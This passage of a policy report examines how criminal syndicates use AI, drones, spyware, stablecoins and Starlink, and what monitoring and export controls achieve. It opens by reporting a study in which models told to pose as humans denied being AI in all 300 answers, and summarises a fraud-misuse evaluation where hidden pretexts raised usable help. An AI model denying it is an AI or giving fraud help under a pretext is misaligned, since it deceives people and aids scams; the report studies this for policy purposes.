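Asking a chat partner directly whether they were an AI didn't help either. The researchers told three leading models to pose as humans, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the models identified itself as an AI in any of the 300 answers.

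Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a conversation over time and looks for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. They tested filters that anyone can add to a product, so the test doesn't measure how well an AI company's investigators can find a network from its accounts.

### Testing models on longer frauds

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much useful help 14 models give to someone planning a fraud. They tested the models on romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft, using scenarios that law enforcement and policy experts helped to check.

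Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, researching a target, faking an identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. One version of the prompts stated the criminal purpose openly, while another asked for the same information under a harmless pretext, such as preparing a security presentation. The tests produced 20,088 answers across 1,674 conversations.

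GPT-4.1 graded how usable each answer was on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could do the work almost alone). Refusals and generic information, which scored 1 or 2, made up 88.5% of answers. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. For two open-weight models whose safety training other developers had deliberately weakened, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more.

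Hiding the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. Simple jailbreaks made almost no difference, nor did presenting the user as part of an organised group. Mai and colleagues didn't try advanced jailbreaks, and they relied on experts to judge what a web search would have found.

The results are reassuring about one kind of help, but a syndicate that already has a playbook doesn't need a chatbot to write one. Scam workers mostly want translations and polished replies, which a model has little reason to refuse. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores may not hold for those on sale in late 2026.

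### A hundred accounts among ten million

An AI company looking for syndicate accounts would face the same problem of false alarms as a gang using face recognition, because such accounts are rare. Suppose syndicates run 100 of a service's 10 million accounts, and a detector that reads messages catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. It would flag 95 syndicate accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged account in 1,050 would belong to a syndicate.

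If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each account, checking them all would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. Banning them all automatically would punish 100,000 customers to stop 95.

Other signals can narrow the list. Imagine that 80% of syndicate accounts share a payment card with several other accounts, compared with 0.5% of innocent ones. Imagine also that 80% of syndicate accounts log in from a device linked to many accounts, compared with 1% of innocent ones. If the signals are independent, requiring all three gives a much better result:

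| Signals required | Syndicate accounts found | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 95 | About 100,000 |
| Messages and payment | 76 | About 500 |
| Messages, payment and device | 61 | About 5 |

The company now misses 39 syndicate accounts instead of five, but it can properly investigate the 66 accounts on its list. Investigators can then find some of the missed accounts by looking for connections to the confirmed ones.

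Real signals are rarely independent. Ten employees of a small business, for example, might share both a card and a computer. If a fifth of the 500 innocent accounts in the second row also had a suspicious device, the final list would contain 100 innocent accounts rather than five.

A tip from another company helps by narrowing the set of accounts to check. Suppose WhatsApp supplies details that match 1,000 accounts, 50 of them run by a syndicate. The message detector alone would find about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag about ten others. About five in six of its flags would then be correct, whereas the same detector was almost useless across the whole service.

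### Cutting off Huione

Payment firms can act against a syndicate without knowing who wrote its messages. The most ambitious recent attempt targeted Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. It owned a payment company and a Telegram marketplace that offered money laundering and other services for scammers. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, concluded that Huione laundered money for North Korean hackers and scam syndicates in Southeast Asia.

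FinCEN proposed measures against Huione in May 2025. On 13 May, Telegram removed channels belonging to Huione's marketplace and to a rival, Xinbi, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. In October, FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) barred US financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione. Foreign banks use these accounts to make payments through the US financial system.

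Much of Huione's trade moved almost at once. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that Huione's volume fell to half its 2024 peak, while daily inflows at another marketplace, Tudou, rose 70-fold and soon approached Huione's former level. Huione owned 30% of Tudou, according to CryptoRank's *Huione Guarantee moves on Telegram handles*, so it stood to profit from customers who moved there. Tudou later wound down as well. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that Xinbi returned to Telegram and was still active after handling $17.9 billion in total.

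The payment company Huione Pay changed its name. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) reports that Cambodia revoked Huione Pay's licence in March 2025 and had licensed a company called H-Pay by June. By November, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione's at its headquarters and several branches. A journalist who called Huione's telephone hotline was told to use the H-Pay app. The administrators of one scam compound made H-Pay the compulsory payment platform.

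Moving was disruptive. In December 2025, after a run on H-Pay, a notice on its door offered customers a plan for delayed repayment. Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026. In June, FinCEN proposed extending its ban to H-Pay and to any "successor entity" that takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. FinCEN expects about 129 US institutions to need four hours each to add H-Pay to their checks, a small burden if the rule makes the next change of name less useful. But the rule wouldn't cover Xinbi, because it is Huione's competitor rather than its successor.

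US sanctions had a more lasting effect on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. Its Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value in the 18 months after the August 2022 sanctions, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025). The software still worked, but as users left, those who remained had less money to hide theirs among. We can't tell from the balances how many criminals moved to another service, so neither case establishes that total laundering fell.

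### Freezing stablecoins

Many scammers collect money in the cryptocurrency USDT, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one US dollar. Its issuer, Tether, can freeze the USDT held at any address. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, counted $1.26 billion frozen across 4,163 addresses in 2025. Even if all of that had come from scams, it would equal only about 7% of the $17 billion that Chainalysis estimates cryptocurrency scams took that year.

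The speed of freezes matters more than their number. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, looked at addresses that Tether froze within a week of their first payment. On one of the two main USDT networks, 41% of the incoming money had already left, and on the other, 72% had. For addresses frozen after 8 to 30 days, the figures were 72% and 82%.

Tether's freezing procedure gives some targets a warning, because several people must approve each freeze and anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal before it takes effect. BlockSec examined 8,310 proposals up to February 2026 and found 449 cases in which targets moved money during this delay, about $215.5 million in total. The fastest took three seconds. According to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, Tether replied to earlier criticism that requiring multiple approvals prevents anyone from freezing money alone.

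Launderers can also spread the money among many people. *Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration* (2025) describes a scheme called "running points", in which launderers recruit individuals through apps such as Telegram to pass stablecoins along. These transfers are harder to detect than those of one hacker moving a large sum.

Tracing software can also flag the wrong party. When someone exchanges one cryptocurrency for another, an automated service may move the money through several internal addresses. *Tracing the Shadows* (2026) warns that programs that simply follow every transfer can label a service's tax or accounting address as a launderer's. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether has unfrozen only 3.6% of the addresses it has blocked. The low rate could mean Tether makes few mistakes or that its mistakes are hard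 to reverse.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

Combining data from messages, payments and devices makes detection more accurate, but it also puts more of an innocent person's private information in one record. Software that monitors suspicious courtships for weeks would have to monitor genuine ones as well. On an encrypted app, it would also need access to messages the platform currently can't read.

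AI companies need records to spot patterns that no single request reveals. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic argues that identifying misuse requires some data retention, and describes users who hid their work by using services that kept no data. Deleting conversations quickly protects customers if someone steals the records or demands them unlawfully, but it could erase the record of a romance-baiting scam's early weeks.

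The same report describes how a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a telecom surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, the feature that wrote a dossier on any phone number no longer required a warrant. This was a government system, but a bribed official could search a similar one for a cartel.

Companies and police can reduce these risks by starting with a victim's report or a court order instead of searching everyone. They can share account identifiers without sharing whole conversations, have outsiders audit searches, and let people challenge a ban or freeze. Each safeguard takes time, which helps a scammer who can empty an account in minutes.

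### Models on private machines

When Anthropic banned the consultant, it cut off the engineering help but did not stop the surveillance, because the Malian platform ran on a local model that Anthropic could not control.

For now, AI companies can monitor many criminals' use of AI. Hughes and colleagues found that cybercrime forum users had mostly adopted mainstream AI products and that the products' safeguards had real effects. Stricter monitoring could drive the more capable users to models they can run themselves. The model that gave the most usable answers in the British fraud tests was a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. A syndicate that switched to such a model might get worse writing but would no longer risk losing its account.

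A scam group that used a private model would still have to contact strangers and collect their money. Messaging, telecom and payment companies could therefore look for the same signs as when people write the messages.

But when a gang uses a private model to search its own street cameras for informers, the search needs no reply or payment from a victim, so these companies would have nothing to notice. Police would probably learn of it only from an informant or a seized computer.

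## What can export controls and sales rules achieve?

Where companies have nothing to monitor, governments could still try to keep the equipment from gangs through export controls or domestic rules on who may buy it. But most of what criminal groups use is on sale almost everywhere.

### How an export control works

A government publishes a list of controlled goods, usually with technical thresholds such as range, payload or computing speed. A company that wants to export a listed product applies for a licence and states who will receive the product and why. Officials can refuse, or require the buyer to promise not to resell the goods, and they sometimes check after delivery that the buyer still has them. Many countries also have a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence even for an unlisted product if the exporter knows the buyer plans a forbidden use.

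Governments built most of this system to keep weapons from other governments. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For their planned grenade-smuggling flight, the Ukrainian pilots needed a drone with a 12-kilogram payload and a range of at least 40 kilometres.

A state is also easier to watch than a cartel, because it orders in bulk over several years for factories that spies can find. A cartel can send a member's relative to a shop with cash. That purchase needs no export licence, so only domestic sales rules, such as identity checks or dealer licences, could stop it.

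### Four tests for a control

A control has a better chance of denying something to a criminal group if it meets four conditions:

1. There are so few suppliers that their refusal would leave the group without the item.
2. The group has no easy substitute.
3. Sales are visible, so that a seller or official can tell who is buying.
4. Enforcement is faster than adaptation.

Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters. Suppose the authorities take *E* days to find and cut off each source, and the group takes *A* days to replace it. If this keeps happening, the group goes without the item for this share of the time:

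*A* / (*A* + *E*)

If the authorities take 450 days to find and cut off a source, and the group takes 30 days to replace it, the group goes without the item for about 6% of the time. If the authorities also take 30 days, the share rises to 50%. Making the item harder to replace also raises the share.

### Drones and their parts

China makes most of the world's small drones, and DJI, a Chinese company, dominates the consumer market. In September 2023 China began to require licences for certain drone equipment, such as some engines and lasers, and banned exports of civilian drones for military use. A year later it dropped temporary limits on some consumer models. It also forbade exporters to sell any civilian drone if they knew the buyer would use it for terrorism, military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

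Export rules are weak because they depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. A dealer in Guadalajara who orders 200 drones can say they are for filming weddings. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, largely with Chinese parts, despite China's ban on military use. If China's rules couldn't keep parts from an army at war, they are unlikely to stop a cartel. Austin Doctor of NCITE told the webinar covered by Small Wars Journal that thousands of individual drones made the flights near the US border in 2025. That is a large number for the police to deal with, but a small share of worldwide sales.

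In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment before companies can sell it, added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its list of security risks. Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026) explains that the FCC will authorise no new foreign models, but owners can keep flying their drones and shops can keep selling models it had already authorised. The rule covers drones of any size and parts including motors, batteries and flight controllers, according to a December 2025 alert from the law firm Wiley. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones and parts on a Pentagon-approved list until 1 January 2027, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026) reports.

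An FCC fact sheet (2025) mentions criminals among those who misuse drones, but the rule can't do much about cartels. It doesn't apply to sales in Mexico, and a group that already drops grenades from older drones doesn't need newer models. The rule might eventually matter more to people who fly drugs into American prisons, since they probably buy their drones in the United States.

European rules are meant to make drone operators identifiable. Ginn and Goodwin describe requirements for registration, remote identification (the drone broadcasts its identity while it flies) and geofencing (software that warns pilots about restricted airspace or keeps the drone out of it). A smuggler can ignore registration and build a drone that broadcasts nothing. The rules still help police a little, because a drone without an identity signal stands out more when most legal drones have one.

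DJI has meanwhile loosened its own restrictions. Its software used to block take-off near airports and some other sensitive sites unless the pilot obtained permission. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, a year after making a similar change in much of Europe. This removed an obstacle for careless or unskilled pilots, but it made little difference to groups that build FPV drones from parts, since those drones don't run DJI's software.

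Researchers have therefore looked for better places to intervene than the finished drone. NCITE's team divides a cartel's drone supply into four stages, sourcing, making, delivering and returning, and looks for ways to disrupt each. Doctor points out that buyers of drone parts face fewer limits than buyers of firearms. Ginn and Goodwin propose licences, export controls or audits for high-payload motors, long-range autopilots and parts for underwater drones. They also suggest working with online marketplaces to spot large or repeated orders.

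Focusing controls on specialist parts makes sense, because anyone with a cheap 3D printer can make a plastic frame, while heavy motors have fewer buyers and are much harder to make at home. But controlling heavy motors would affect smuggling more than bombing, because a $600 FPV drone carrying a small explosive would fall below any sensible payload threshold.

Even the heavy models have legitimate uses. Smugglers who flew weapons from Egypt into Israel modified several DJI drones, including the FlyCart 30, a delivery drone that carried nine or ten rifles per flight, and the Agras T30, which farmers use to spray crops. A licence requirement for heavy drones would therefore mainly affect farmers and delivery companies. Restrictions on thermal cameras would likewise affect search-and-rescue teams.

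Controls may be better aimed at the AI guidance modules that let a drone follow a target after losing contact with its pilot. Relatively few companies make reliable ones, their main customers are armies, and no study has confirmed that a Latin American criminal group has used one in an attack. Controls wouldn't stop attacks by human pilots, but they could delay when a cartel needs fewer pilots. That opportunity may not last, since trained vision software is widely available and the Ukrainian pilots thought the obstacles were already shrinking.

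### Advanced chips

The most powerful AI chips have fewer suppliers than anything else a criminal might want. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's. The United States has required licences to export such chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to many other countries, including Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where many scam compounds operate. It has since revised the rules several times. In January 2026, for example, it began to review sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

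A fraud syndicate does not need these chips. In the division in Myanmar, about 260 people worked on the first two stages of romance-baiting. Under the same assumptions as the earlier cost calculation, if each worker handled 30 conversations, a model doing their work would have to manage 7,800. With 20 replies a day in each conversation and 6,000 tokens read for each reply, it would read about 940 million tokens a day, or 11,000 a second. Summaries and other background tasks would double that to 22,000 a second.

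If one gaming graphics card can process 5,000 tokens a second with a small open-weight model, five cards would handle the average load, and ten would probably cover busy hours. Cloning a voice or matching faces from a few dozen cameras also takes only ordinary hardware. A threshold low enough to stop the syndicate would also cover the computers of millions of gamers, students and researchers.

Chip controls could matter more to a group that wanted to train a leading model or run hundreds of hacking agents on a very large model. But such a group could still rent computing power or use a stolen account.

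### AI models that companies host and models anyone can copy

The company that runs a model can refuse service to anyone it identifies as a criminal. But detecting those accounts is difficult, and refusal achieves less the better the other models criminals can switch to. Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes specialised scam software built mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A worker trafficked to Myanmar said he used such software to chat with more than 100 people in a typical shift.

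Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* identifies two suites of this software, and both companies' models worked alongside others. If one AI company closed its accounts, the software's maker could send the same messages to another model, so the maker may be a better target than any single AI company. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency that investigators could trace, and if sales stopped, buyers would have to find and learn new software. But the software also has legitimate uses, so selling it isn't proof of a crime.

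Refusing to supply an open-weight model has no effect on a group that has already downloaded it. The developer can remove the model from its website but can't delete other people's copies, so a new rule could affect only unreleased models.

American policy has hardly tried to restrict open-weight models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. An American rule would do little about Chinese companies' open-weight models, some of which are among the best available.

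The case for restricting future releases depends on what the next model would let criminals do that they can't do already. Existing open models can translate and write friendly messages, so holding back a stronger one would do little to hinder romance-baiting. But a more capable model might carry out hacking attacks that current ones can't. Developers could test for this before release, when they can still decide to keep the weights private. Delaying a release would hurt researchers, who use open weights to study how models work and find their flaws, and small companies that can't afford a hosted service.

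### Spyware

Spyware should be easier to control than drones. Advanced spyware is expensive, and companies usually sell it to governments under multi-year contracts. Israel requires NSO Group to get a licence before exporting Pegasus, and European Union rules require licences for many exports of surveillance technology.

Such a licence covers the sale to a government, but not a corrupt officer who later sells the product to a cartel, as the unnamed DEA official alleged, or uses it to infect a phone on the cartel's behalf.

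Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. A code of practice followed in April 2025, supported by more than 20 governments. The code encourages states to control exports and to supervise their own agencies' use of such tools. But it is voluntary, and Israel was not among its first supporters.

Supervising how agencies use spyware is the part most relevant to organised crime. A supplier could require a court order number for each target and keep a log that police can't alter, and an outside auditor could compare the two. If an agency couldn't explain why it had targeted a journalist or a protected witness, the supplier could suspend its access. This would work only if the auditor were independent and the supplier were willing to lose a customer. In Mexico, as many as 25 companies had sold spyware to the police, so an agency cut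 off by one might buy from another.

A cartel that couldn't get spyware could still learn whom somebody had been calling. It could bribe a phone company employee or, like the armed groups in Catatumbo, stop people at a roadblock and look through their phones.

Badly drafted controls can also hinder the people who look for spyware. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers objected that they might need licences to share details of a software flaw with colleagues abroad. The Arrangement's members agreed on clearer exemptions in 2017.

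### Satellite terminals near scam compounds

The best test of cutting off a supplier comes from Myanmar. After Thailand cut cross-border internet connections in February 2025, scam compounds relied more heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, found 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds that April, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability*.

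SpaceX was slow to act against scammers using Starlink, even though the service seemed an ideal chokepoint. Starlink was by far the most popular satellite internet service, and SpaceX can locate a terminal and switch it off remotely. The Japan Times (2025) reported that California prosecutors had warned Starlink about the scammers in July 2024 and received no response. In October 2025, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the company had disabled them.

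The number does not show how much fraud stopped. Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, found that at least two compounds were still using Starlink in December. An employee at one of them said that three terminals had stopped working but a fourth still worked. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud* announced that prosecutors were seeking warrants to seize terminals at another site.

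Scammers in new compounds also obtained terminals. Satellite images showed at least 25 compounds built in Myanmar after the crackdown, and device data showed scammers using Starlink at 13 or more of them between March and May 2026. This evidence, from the Associated Press investigation, is grade 2. It makes it hard to argue that the 2025 cut-off had ended scammers' access to Starlink.

In July 2026 SpaceX took much broader action, restricting terminals that operated outside their authorised country or had roamed abroad for too long, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. An unnamed telecommunications expert told the outlet that new, unregistered terminals could no longer be activated either. The policy was part of a worldwide campaign against unauthorised use, so scammers were probably not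 its only target.

This time some scam companies did give up Starlink, but they soon had another connection. By mid-August, syndicates south of Myawaddy were using fibre-optic cables that ran from the town through active conflict zones, according to local sources cited in Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. In October, Thai police found a 350-metre cable that crossed the border from two village houses to an illegal casino and a suspected scam centre. Tom's Hardware's *Thai cops bust 'audacious' cross-border fiberoptic cable running to Myanmar scam compound* reports that it carried six terabytes a day.

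Many civilians had no such alternative. Myanmar's authorities have cut phone and internet services in more than 40% of townships, and people there use Starlink to receive money from relatives and warnings of air strikes. On 17 July, 255 civil society groups asked SpaceX to target scam syndicates rather than all users, according to Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*. The rights group Athan estimated that SpaceX cut off more than 20% of the terminals in Myanmar between June and October.

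On 7 November, military aircraft bombed a school and nearby homes in Kani Township, killing 11 people, four of them children. Local resistance forces had learned of the attack beforehand, but a resident quoted in Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) said the warning couldn't reach the village because it had no Starlink connection. About a month earlier, people in another village had received a warning in time to leave, and nobody was hurt. One resident's account can't prove that the restrictions caused the deaths, but it shows the risk to civilians when a company disables terminals across a whole region. Later in November, DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026) reported further outages in western Myanmar.

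A few places did get a substitute. Residents of the border town of Payathonzu reported that 4G mobile service became available in early August, according to Burma News International's *ATOM, Mytel Mobile Services Restored in Payathonzu Following Starlink Shutdown Reports*.

The Stimson Center recommends a narrower approach: SpaceX and its competitors should check who their customers are and regularly disable terminals at known compounds. That would spare most villages and shorten the time each compound stays online. But companies have little financial reason to do it. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications scholar at Penn State University, told the Associated Press that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that can penalise companies for doing too little against scams, while the United States still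 relied on voluntary cooperation in mid-2026.

Pressure on American companies would also leave many connections unaffected. At four compounds the Associated Press studied, US-registered companies carried only about one in five device signals.

### Are delay and higher prices worth having?

Defenders of controls reply that even imperfect controls help. A group that has to find a smuggler, pay more and wait three months commits fewer crimes in the meantime, and police get more chances to catch it. Delay also gives governments time to install defences. If sellers have to record who buys heavy-lift drones, investigators may be able to trace a crashed drone to its buyer.

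The argument is strongest for poorer groups. Before some syndicates abandoned Starlink, they paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht (up to about $9,000) for a terminal that normally cost about 30,000 baht. In the Chainalysis data, the median AI-linked scam took in about $9,000 in roughly two days, while the median scam without AI links would need more than two weeks. A villager in Sagaing might never be able to afford that. Higher prices can therefore push out small gangs and ordinary users while the richest syndicates carry on.

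Delay also achieves less if the group has a substitute. A cartel that has to wait three months for a drone may send gunmen instead, and the operators of a compound without satellite internet may need only a few weeks to lay a cable. Controls therefore make most sense for things a group can't yet do another way.

In close cases, the decision should depend on how much a control would burden or harm people who aren't criminals. If 10,000 farmers each spent two hours getting a licence for a heavy drone, the total would be about ten years of one person's work. That might be acceptable if the records helped police break up a few arms-smuggling networks. It is much harder to justify cutting off a conflict zone's only internet connection to inconvenience scammers who can lay a cable instead.

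The ratings below are judgements about criminal groups only. A control that does little against them may still work well against a state.

| Control | Few suppliers? | No easy substitute? | Visible sales? | Enforcement faster than adaptation? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on ordinary drones and parts | Partly | No | No | No | Slightly higher prices |
| Registration, remote identification and geofencing | Partly | No | Partly | No | Some help in tracing careless users |
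| Licences for heavy-lift drones and specialist parts | Partly | Partly | Yes, if sellers keep records | Possibly | Delays for smugglers, few for bombers |
| Controls on AI guidance modules | Yes, for now | Partly, since human pilots can do much of the work | Mostly | Possibly | A useful delay |
| Advanced chip controls | Yes | No | Partly | Not needed for fraud | Almost none on fraud or voice cloning |
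| Refusal of service by AI companies | Partly | No | Partly | Sometimes | Disruption and loss of better models |
| Limits on open-weight models | No | No | No | No, for released models | None on existing copies, possible delay for future ones |
| Spyware licences with audits of use | Partly | Partly | The sale, but not its misuse | Rarely | Fewer abuses if auditors are independent |
| Satellite cut-offs at known compounds | Mostly | No | Partly, by location | Not so far | Short interruptions |
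| Satellite cut-offs across a region | Mostly | No for syndicates, often yes for villagers | Partly | Briefly | Some syndicates switch to cable, and civilians lose a lifeline |
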